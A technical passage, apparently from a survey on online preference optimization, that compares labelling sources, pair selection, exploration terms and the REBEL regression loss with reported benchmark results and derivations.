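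They had also trained a preference model, which takes both responses as input together. On RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better response, it did about as well as the reward model on chat and safety and much better on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%). They still used the reward model because scoring eight responses takes eight passes, while comparing every pair takes 28. It is also easy to subtract a length penalty from a score, which they wanted to be able to do because their early runs had shown a strong bias towards long answers.

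A fixed reward model brings back the problem that fresh responses were supposed to solve, because it learned from responses that other models wrote before training began but has to score responses from a policy that keeps moving away from them. The policy can move very far. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic run in which the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the starting model's averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Training also pushes the policy towards the reward model's mistakes, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely whether they are good or only overrated.

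Guo and colleagues tested this by running online DPO twice, once with a language model as annotator and once with a fixed reward model. The reward model version won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the other. They attribute this to the drift, but the reward model was trained to imitate a language model's labels and may have been the weaker judge from the start. Checking its accuracy on new responses at several points in training would distinguish these explanations. Retraining it during the run would reduce the drift but make the pipeline more complicated and expensive.

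### A separate language model

A language model that labels from written instructions needs no preference dataset of its own. Guo and colleagues call their version online AI feedback. In most of their experiments, the policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 and the annotator was the large version. Each update follows the online loop described earlier, with two responses per prompt. The annotator reads the instructions, the prompt and both responses, then answers "1" or "2". Its probabilities for these two answers serve as the responses' scores. It repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, and the response with the higher average score is chosen.

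The pairwise loss is interchangeable. Besides DPO, Guo and colleagues tried IPO, which pulls the log-ratio margin towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing once the margin is large enough. Human raters compared the online and offline versions:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| TL;DR, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |
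| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On TL;DR, raters preferred the online versions about 66% of the time on average. In a four-way comparison on the same task, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, ahead of offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF (RLHF with AI labels instead of human ones). Online DPO wrote longer summaries than the other methods, but it still scored higher among summaries of similar length. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving.

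These comparisons change both the responses and the annotator, because the offline versions learned from human labels on older responses. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with smaller annotators, and the results suggest that the annotator matters a great deal. Human raters gave the policy's summaries an average of 3.95 out of 5 with the large annotator. With an annotator of the policy's own size, the average was 3.41, slightly below the 3.46 of offline DPO. Feedback from the extra-small annotator still improved the larger PaLM 2-S, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a good response than to write one.

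The written prompt also makes it easy to change the goal. On the helpfulness task, Guo and colleagues asked the annotator to prefer responses that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". The average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. With a reward model, the same change would have required new labels and another training run. The shorter responses were less useful. The raters' average score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

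PaLM 2-L agreed with human labels on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. He et al. ran a similar check on ten other models. For every model and task they tested, the models agreed with people more often when they scored each response separately than when they compared the two directly. The gap was widest on harmlessness, where GPT-4 agreed with people 79% of the time when scoring and 56% when comparing. He et al. averaged the agreement rates for the two response orders rather than the scores, so a model that favours one position loses more here than it would in Guo et al.'s procedure. On TL;DR, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that scored responses separately did about as well as GPT-4 did when comparing them. The Llama 3 models gave so many invalid judgements on harmlessness that He et al. could not report a figure, which they attributed to the models' safety training.

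The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that language-model judges can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent criteria. Training magnifies these preferences. When He and colleagues ran online DPO with AI labels, helpful responses averaged 654 characters, compared with 275 under offline DPO, while harmless responses shrank from 115 characters to 45. Win rates rose on both tasks, but another language model judged the responses.

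### The policy itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy label its own responses instead of using a separate annotator. They hoped to avoid the limit set by a frozen reward model, which cannot improve during training. A policy that labels its own responses might get better at judging them as it gets better at writing them.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and then graded them. It could give each response up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because grades varied between attempts, the model graded every response three times, and the average was used. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a DPO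 pair, unless their grades were equal. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Both abilities improved, but the table gives raw win rates, with no correction for responses that more than doubled in length. Most of the gain in judging came from the evaluation examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered against human rankings. Agreement was 65.1% without those examples. They added nearly 14 points, and self-training added three. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. With another five-point scale from earlier work, agreement before any evaluation training was only 26.6%. The method did little for mathematics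 and logical reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, and later experiments support this. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the gains slowed but did not stop altogether. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. The Arena-Hard score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and was 8.8 after the fourth, a difference within the margin of error.

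Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses becoming too similar. Both come from the same improving model, so the worst response improves along with the best. As judged by GPT-4o mini, the quality gap within a pair shrank ninefold over the run. When the two responses are nearly the same, the upward and downward pushes of the DPO gradient nearly cancel. They therefore also drew rejected responses from the initial model, which raised the final LC win rate to 25.7%. Drawing some chosen responses from a temporarily trained, more advanced model brought it to 27.9%. This took two rounds instead of four, but each round needed two training runs.

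Replacing the self-judge with the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ, an off-the-shelf judging model, gave similar results, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. Self-judgement thus had no special advantage, and a policy that can grade itself will still usually learn more from a better judge.

Small models have a more basic difficulty in that they often give responses the same grade, and equal grades produce no pair. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Mistral-7B, which gave about 80% of its own responses four out of five. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), 5,000 prompts with four responses each yielded about 3,600 usable pairs for one version of Mistral-7B and about 3,100 for another. Xu, Liu and colleagues avoid grading by asking the model for one answer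 that deserves ten out of ten and another that deserves less, then labelling the two accordingly. Their best model reached an LC win rate of 34.5%, though it had already trained on ordinary preference data. The labels are correct only if the model does write a worse answer when asked, and the procedure does not check this.

A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies a simpler case, where a response's reward is its own log-probability under the current policy. The closed form for the best policy shows what this does when each round uses the latest model as its reference:

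$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\log\pi_t/\beta}=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, every round squares the policy's probabilities and rescales them. If the policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the more common answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This consistency helps if the policy's most likely answer tends to be right, but it also makes the policy more certain of its mistakes. The rounds add no new information, and progress ends when the policy always gives the same answer. Using a grading prompt is less circular, because the model can give a low grade to a response it was likely to write, but the grades still draw only on what the model already knows.

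### An answer checker

Mathematics problems often have a known answer, and a program can compare it with the last line of a response. This costs almost nothing per response, and the checker does not become less accurate as the policy changes. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* on such labels: the model writes several worked solutions to each problem, and solutions with the correct answer become chosen and those with a wrong answer rejected. Their loss adds a term to DPO, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write as

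$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The term discourages the policy from making a correct solution less likely, which plain DPO permits.

The two earlier cases, one with log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$ and the other with $-10$ and $-15$, have the same DPO loss of 0.47. If the chosen solution has 100 tokens and a log-probability of $-100$ under the reference policy, and $\alpha=0.5$, the extra term is 0.49 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The total losses are then 0.96 and 1.02, so training now favours the policy that has become more likely to write the correct solution. Dividing by the length stops long solutions from dominating the loss.

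A checker of this kind cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. It also yields fewer pairs as the policy improves, because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution. With four attempts per problem, a policy that is right half the time produces a usable pair for 88% of problems, but a policy that is right 95% of the time does so for only 19%.

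Automatic checks also work for some properties of ordinary text. In the paper that introduced iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium to stop repeating itself. They generated one continuation with a method that blocks repeated three-word sequences and another without it, and kept the pair if a program found a repetition in the second. DPO on about 49,000 such pairs reduced the average number of repetitions per response from about 15 to close to the human level of 0.9. The program did not measure quality, so they also had to check that the new text still resembled what people had written.

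### Combining several views in one label

Personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer, and the people who ask for it tend to reward flattery. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore base their labels on the views of the people it affects. Given a description of a conflict between people, a frozen copy of the policy lists those involved besides the user and keeps the three most relevant. The policy then writes ten responses, some of them from the other people's points of view, because its ordinary answers would nearly all side with the user. The frozen copy plays the user and each of the three others, and decides whether each would accept or veto each response. Responses that all four accept are labelled chosen and the rest rejected, so a majority cannot overrule one person whom the advice would harm.

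They trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs for three rounds with Pang and colleagues' loss, which worked better here than plain DPO. When users said they planned to do something harmful, the share of responses endorsing the plan, among those that took a clear position, fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, the model sided with the narrator 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. It also blamed innocent narrators more often.

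This is still self-labelling, and the simulated people may be stereotypes. Replacing the frozen copy with stronger models gave varying results, though GPT-5.5 did about as well as Qwen3-8B. As a side effect of the training, some models began to answer as if they were one of the people in the story and described their own hurt feelings. An extra round of training, with answers in an assistant's voice as the chosen responses, fixed this.

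## Which responses to pair

DPO learns only from the pairs of responses an annotator has judged, so developers have to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, how random the sampling should be, which two responses to pair, and whether to include responses from other sources.

### Two random responses, or the best and worst of many

The simplest scheme draws two responses and labels them, as Guo and colleagues did. Many iterative recipes draw more and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Meng and colleagues drew five, and Dong and colleagues drew eight. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averages 2.3 standard deviations with five responses, 2.8 with eight and 5.5 with 200.

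Preference labels are more reliable when the two responses' scores are further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the lower-scoring response 48% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1, but 12% of the time when they differ by 2.

Generating more responses per prompt takes more compute. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO with Dong and colleagues' SFT model and prompts, but sampled two responses per prompt instead of eight. Their model had a lower LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Dong and colleagues' final model (27.3% versus 31.7%) but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (24.9 versus 23.1). They warn that a different random seed can shift either score by three or four points, so this comparison doesn't show whether eight responses are worth the extra compute.

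Sampling far more responses per prompt doesn't help by itself. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four Llama 3 and Mistral models, then trained each model on pairs of its best and worst responses. As the number of responses grew, results fluctuated or got worse, though Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined.

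To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it usually worked best. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an LC win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the conventional method. The best response also worked well as the chosen one, but the worst was a poor choice for the rejected one.

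Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably bad in some obvious way, so the policy quickly learns to tell it from the best one. The margin then widens and the pair stops contributing to the gradient.

Their practical recipe takes the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of a random five as rejected. Drawing more responses then did improve results, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. Avoiding the very worst responses may therefore matter more than picking one at an exact distance from the mean.

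### Pairs with a small gap

Pairs that are too close in quality hurt performance much more. When Xiao and colleagues paired responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses one above it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 34.6%. Both responses are good, so the model learns little from the pair about what to avoid. Even so, none of the pairings they tried made a model worse than it was before DPO.

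This is an argument for a margin filter, which drops pairs whose scores differ by less than some threshold. A filter removes the least reliable labels, but it also changes the mix of prompts, because it drops those that the policy always answers well and those that it always answers badly. (The developers of REBEL and of DNO, a Nash-based method, made their own choices about sample counts and gaps.)

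Developers can also keep every pair and use soft labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, weight both orderings of a pair by the probabilities that the score gap implies, much as Mistral's developers did for Ministral 3. When two responses nearly tie, training then pulls the log-ratio margin towards zero instead of treating one response as the definite winner.

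### Temperature

The sampling temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature $\tau$, the model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 85% and 15%, and a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 76% and 24%. These small changes compound over hundreds of tokens.

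Sampling at a low temperature produces near-duplicates with small score gaps. Raising the temperature adds variety and widens the gaps, but it also produces mistakes that the policy would rarely make in normal use, so the pairs are no longer strictly on-policy. As a compromise, Dong and colleagues sampled half of the answers with more randomness. Xiao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 throughout, so their advice on sample counts may not carry over to other temperatures.

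### A theory of samplers

Shi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for pairing good responses with bad ones. They analyse an idealised policy with a finite list of responses, one adjustable parameter per response, and rewards between 0 and 1. The error $\delta$ on a pair is the true reward gap minus the gap the policy implies, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio margin.

When the error is small, the pair's contribution to the DPO gradient is roughly proportional to $\sigma'(z)\,\delta$, where $z$ is the true reward gap and $\sigma'$ the slope of the sigmoid. The slope is steepest at $z=0$ and flattens as the gap grows, so the policy corrects its errors on widely separated pairs more slowly. Drawing each pair with a probability proportional to the inverse of the slope evens this out:

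$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$$

The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses uniformly from the list. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response with weight $e^{r}$, which favours good responses, and the other with weight $e^{-r}$, which favours bad ones. The ideal sampler mixes the two schemes.

With exact gradients, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$ under uniform sampling and $0.5^{2^T-1}$ under the mixed sampler, which uses the true rewards. Developers don't know the true rewards, but a version that uses the policy's implied rewards has a bound of $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the bound for this version is about $2\times10^{-7}$, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

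Shi and colleagues treat ordinary online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, as a case of uniform sampling. Pairing the best and worst of several draws approximates the reward-guided part of the mixture. The large speed-up requires exact gradients. With noisy gradients, they prove only that the mixed samplers quickly reduce the error to about the level of the noise, and they leave open how well uniform sampling does.

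Their practical algorithm draws some pairs from the current policy. For the others, it draws one response from a policy that exaggerates the changes from the reference, $\propto\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$, and one from a policy that partly undoes them, $\propto\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the trained model beat the reference on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a set of general prompts, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. Most of the gain over ordinary DPO therefore came from sampling from the current policy, which on-policy DPO also does. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results, and the lead of 0.9 points over on-policy DPO on general prompts is smaller than the variation between seeds.

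### Adding responses from other models

Shi and colleagues take the available responses as given, but a weak policy may have no good ones to offer. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tests this by training three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy pairs and UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs. The same small ranking model labelled both kinds. The LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

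| Round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's preference training, did best with on-policy pairs in both rounds. Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning and did best with off-policy pairs followed by on-policy ones. Phi-2's performance barely changed with any combination.

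The paper explains this by proposing that alignment has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model needs diverse responses, which its own samples don't provide. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it needs high-quality ones. This explanation would be circular if a model's stage could only be identified by seeing which data worked better, so the paper also proposes a test that estimates whether the off-policy responses or the model's own are closer to the distribution the annotator prefers.

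Other experiments also show that the better source of pairs depends on how strong the starting model is. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares pairs from the policy with pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's pairs worked much better for a Mistral model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

A pair can also combine an on-policy response with an off-policy one, so that the policy compares something it does write with something it might not have produced itself. *AIR* (2025) took four responses from a Llama-3.1-8B SFT model and four from other models. Pairing one of the policy's responses with each of the four outside responses beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. All versions used four pairs per prompt with the same distribution of score gaps, so wider gaps cannot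 explain the result.

The task may matter as well. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues from its experiments that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The Llama 3 results above are hard to reconcile with the claim about open-ended tasks, because AlpacaEval consists largely of open-ended requests and on-policy pairs gained 17 points over off-policy ones.

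Training can also reuse pairs from earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues keep them all, which preserves the evidence against bad responses that the current policy no longer generates. Many of these pairs have wide margins by then and contribute little to the gradient, so keeping them mainly adds training time.

### Good responses that never turn up

Sampling from the policy works only if some of the samples are good. A response with probability 0.001 has about a 0.8% chance of appearing among eight samples and an 18% chance among 200. If it never appears, annotators can't label it, and DPO can raise its probability only as a side effect of training on other responses.

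Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. They construct a problem with two responses, in which the reference policy rarely writes the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a chance that online DPO stays well short of the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one pair each, and that chance does not shrink as $\beta$ does. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and it does not arise when the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often.

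### Adding an exploration term to the loss

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In round $t$, the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_t}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss over $\mathcal{D}_t$, all the pairs collected so far. The second runs over the responses $\tilde y_i$ sampled from the reference policy. Each pair contains one such response and one from the current policy, because drawing both from the current policy can stop the method from exploring. Minimising the second sum makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

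Suppose the policy writes A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1% of the time. Nearly every pair then consists of two copies of A, so the margin is zero whatever the policy does, and the DPO term has no gradient. The new term still lowers the probability of A, which raises that of B until B gets sampled. The DPO term then raises the probability of B further if the annotator prefers it, and lowers it if not. A real model has a vast number of alternatives, most of them worse, so $\alpha$ has to be small.

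This is a form of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a principle from reinforcement learning: act on the most favourable view that the data still allow, and either that view is right or the outcome corrects it. The link to the new term comes from rearranging the DPO reward formula for a reference response:

$$\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

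The left side is the highest value the RLHF objective can reach for this prompt, so lowering the probability of $\tilde y$ corresponds to a more optimistic estimate of that value.

XPO is guaranteed, with high probability, to produce at least one policy close to the optimum, and the number of pairs it needs does not grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. Halving the gap to the optimum takes roughly four times as many pairs. The number also depends on how well a single, ideally chosen distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might write, but not on how well the reference policy covers it. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the candidate policies include the optimal one, and that the loss is minimised exactly, which is hard to do in practice.

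After three rounds, XPO had an LC win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO, and scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9. Both gains are smaller than the three to four points that changing the seed can produce.

### Other exploration terms and their results

Two methods from the same month use nearly the same term. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents SELM, which also penalises the log-probability of the reference policy's responses, but resets the reference after every round. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents VPO, which lets developers choose which policy's typical responses to avoid. For offline training, VPO reverses the term's sign to keep the model close to that policy.

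*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents COPO, which instead rewards the policy for responses that are rare in the data. The bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of times a response has occurred and $\lambda$ is a constant. Exact repeats of long responses are too rare to count, so a small network estimates $N$ from the language model's internal representation of the text. It learns to predict random coin flips of $+1$ or $-1$, with a new flip for every occurrence. The best prediction for a response that occurred $N$ times is the average of its $N$ flips, whose square is $1/N$ in expectation. Similar responses have similar representations, so they share a count. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Bai and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only about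 as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, question the theory behind SELM and VPO. They show that rewarding a high optimum of the KL-penalised objective has no effect on the resulting policy, since adding a constant to every reward raises that optimum and leaves the policy unchanged. But SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses, and VPO fixes an average reward at zero, so adding a constant gains nothing in either method. Li and colleagues accept that the terms used in practice encourage exploration. Their own family of terms, GEB, extends to penalties other than the KL divergence and applies only to rejected responses, so it does not make chosen ones less likely.

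| Experiment, after three rounds | Iterative DPO | With an exploration term |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: Llama 3 8B SFT, LC win rate | 27.3% | XPO 29.4% |
| Bai and colleagues: Zephyr-7B, LC win rate | 22.2% | SELM 24.3%, COPO 26.9% |
| Bai and colleagues: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LC win rate | 33.2% | SELM 34.7%, COPO 35.5% |
| Li and colleagues: Mistral-Instruct, win rate against the starting model | 78.4% | SELM 77.6%, VPO 78.6%, XPO 79.7%, GEB 79.7–81.0% |
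| Li and colleagues: Llama 3 8B SFT, win rate against the starting model | 73.1% | VPO 71.6%, XPO 72.4%, SELM 74.2%, GEB 74.3–75.0% |

Each new method does best in its own developers' experiments, and in Li and colleagues' tests the older ones sometimes fall behind plain iterative DPO. COPO has the largest lead, but most of it must come from something other than exploration, such as the direct effect of the extra term on the loss. COPO was already 5.9 points ahead of DPO on Zephyr after the first round, when all methods train on responses from the same starting model and exploration cannot yet have improved the data. After the third round, it was 4.7 points ahead. SELM's lead looks more like an effect of exploration, since it was level with DPO after one round and ahead after three.

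Exploration should matter most where good responses are rare, and Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics. They started with 17,000 problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. On AIME 2025, a difficult competition, the model trained with DPO solved 23.2% of the problems within 16 attempts, and those trained with GEB variants solved 28.2% to 29.5%. With GEB, the average over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.9% to about 62%. GEB's gains in win rate were below three points on ordinary chat prompts, where the policy already writes acceptable answers most of the time.

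## REBEL: fitting differences in reward

Most of the methods described so far score responses with a reward model and then keep only the order of the scores, so a narrow win and a large one produce the same label. REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL", trains on the size of the difference instead. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a simpler replacement for PPO, which needs a second network to predict rewards and a clipping rule to limit each update.

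### From the penalised update to a squared loss

Each round of REBEL aims at the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy. (Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$.) This is the RLHF objective with a reference that resets every round, so the DPO derivation carries over with $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best next policy is $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$, and any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt satisfy

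$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

DPO puts the left side through the Bradley-Terry model, because preference data contain no scores. When a reward model is available, the right side is a known number, and training can simply push the two sides together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}}=\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2$$

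This is an ordinary least-squares regression in which the log-ratio margin, multiplied by $\beta$, is the prediction. The whole algorithm is:

1. Take a batch of prompts. For each one, draw a response $y$ from $\pi_t$ and a response $y'$ from a base distribution $\mu$.
2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Record their log-probabilities under $\pi_t$, which stay fixed for the rest of the round.
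4. Starting from $\pi_t$, take gradient steps that lower the average squared loss on the batch.
5. Use the result as $\pi_{t+1}$ and go back to step 1.

The base distribution can be an existing dataset or $\pi_t$ itself. Gao and colleagues draw both responses from $\pi_t$ in their summarisation runs, with 512 prompts per batch and four passes over each batch. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the same on-policy version, with a fixed number of gradient steps per batch.

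A reference that resets every round leaves the total distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ unchecked, so for summarisation Gao and colleagues subtract $\gamma\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from the reward model's score. Putting this adjusted reward into the update gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0^{\gamma/\beta}\,\pi_t^{1-\gamma/\beta}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

with $r$ now the unadjusted score. This is the compromise between a fixed and a reset reference from earlier, with $\alpha=\gamma/\beta$. If every round were exact, the policy would settle at $\pi_0\,e^{r/\gamma}$. The summarisation runs used $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, so each round takes a cautious step towards a target that lies far from the starting model.

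### The same pairs under REBEL and DPO

Suppose $\beta=2$ and a batch contains two pairs of responses, with scores that differ by 2 in the first pair and 0.1 in the second. REBEL's target margins are $2/2=1.0$ and $0.1/2=0.05$. The odds of the better response against the worse one should therefore grow during the round by a factor of $e^{1.0}\approx2.72$ in the first pair and $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$ in the second. If the responses in each pair started equally likely, the better one would end with 73% of their combined probability in the first pair and 51% in the second.

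Online DPO with hard labels treats the two pairs alike. Both start with a loss of 0.69 and the same gradient weight, and neither has a finite target, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When the margin of the nearly tied pair reaches 1.0, DPO still pushes it up, though less strongly. REBEL would push it back down, because the prediction of 2 is far above the true gap of 0.1.

Human labels keep some information about the size of the reward gap between two responses. People disagree more often about nearly tied pairs, and their contradictory labels keep the learned margin small for those pairs. Labels that always favour the response with the higher reward-model score never conflict, so they lose this information.

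Soft labels also preserve the reward gap. The soft-label loss has the same target margins as REBEL, but its gradient responds differently to large gaps. The table gives the size of the initial gradient for a pair, taken with respect to the product of $\beta$ and the margin.

| Loss | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO with soft labels | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
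| REBEL | 0.2 | 4 | 20 |

With the squared loss, a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate a batch. REBEL is also sensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, but doubling the scores doubles every target margin, which has the same effect on the targets as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ that works with one reward model may therefore not work with another. Hard labels stay the same whether the scores are shifted or doubled.

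### Mirror descent and natural policy gradient

If the regression were perfect for every possible response, each round would produce exactly $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$, the mirror descent update. This update is known never to lower the average reward from one round to the next, to keep each new policy close to the last when the reward is bounded, and to shrink the shortfall from the best policy in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds.

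A language model cannot perform this update exactly, because it would have to adjust the probability of every response separately. Natural policy gradient, an algorithm from 2001, is a classic approximation. An ordinary policy gradient takes a small step in the model's parameters, but a small change in some parameters can alter the output a great deal. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring the step by how much the output distribution changes:

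$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to each combination of parameters, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

Gao and colleagues show that REBEL's regression gives a natural policy gradient step if the log-ratios are replaced by their linear approximation around the current parameters and the resulting least-squares problem is solved exactly. REBEL instead runs ordinary gradient descent on the original regression, which avoids computing the Fisher information matrix.

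The link to simpler algorithms is just as close. At the first gradient step of a round, the margin is zero and the gradient of the REBEL loss is

$$-2\beta\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

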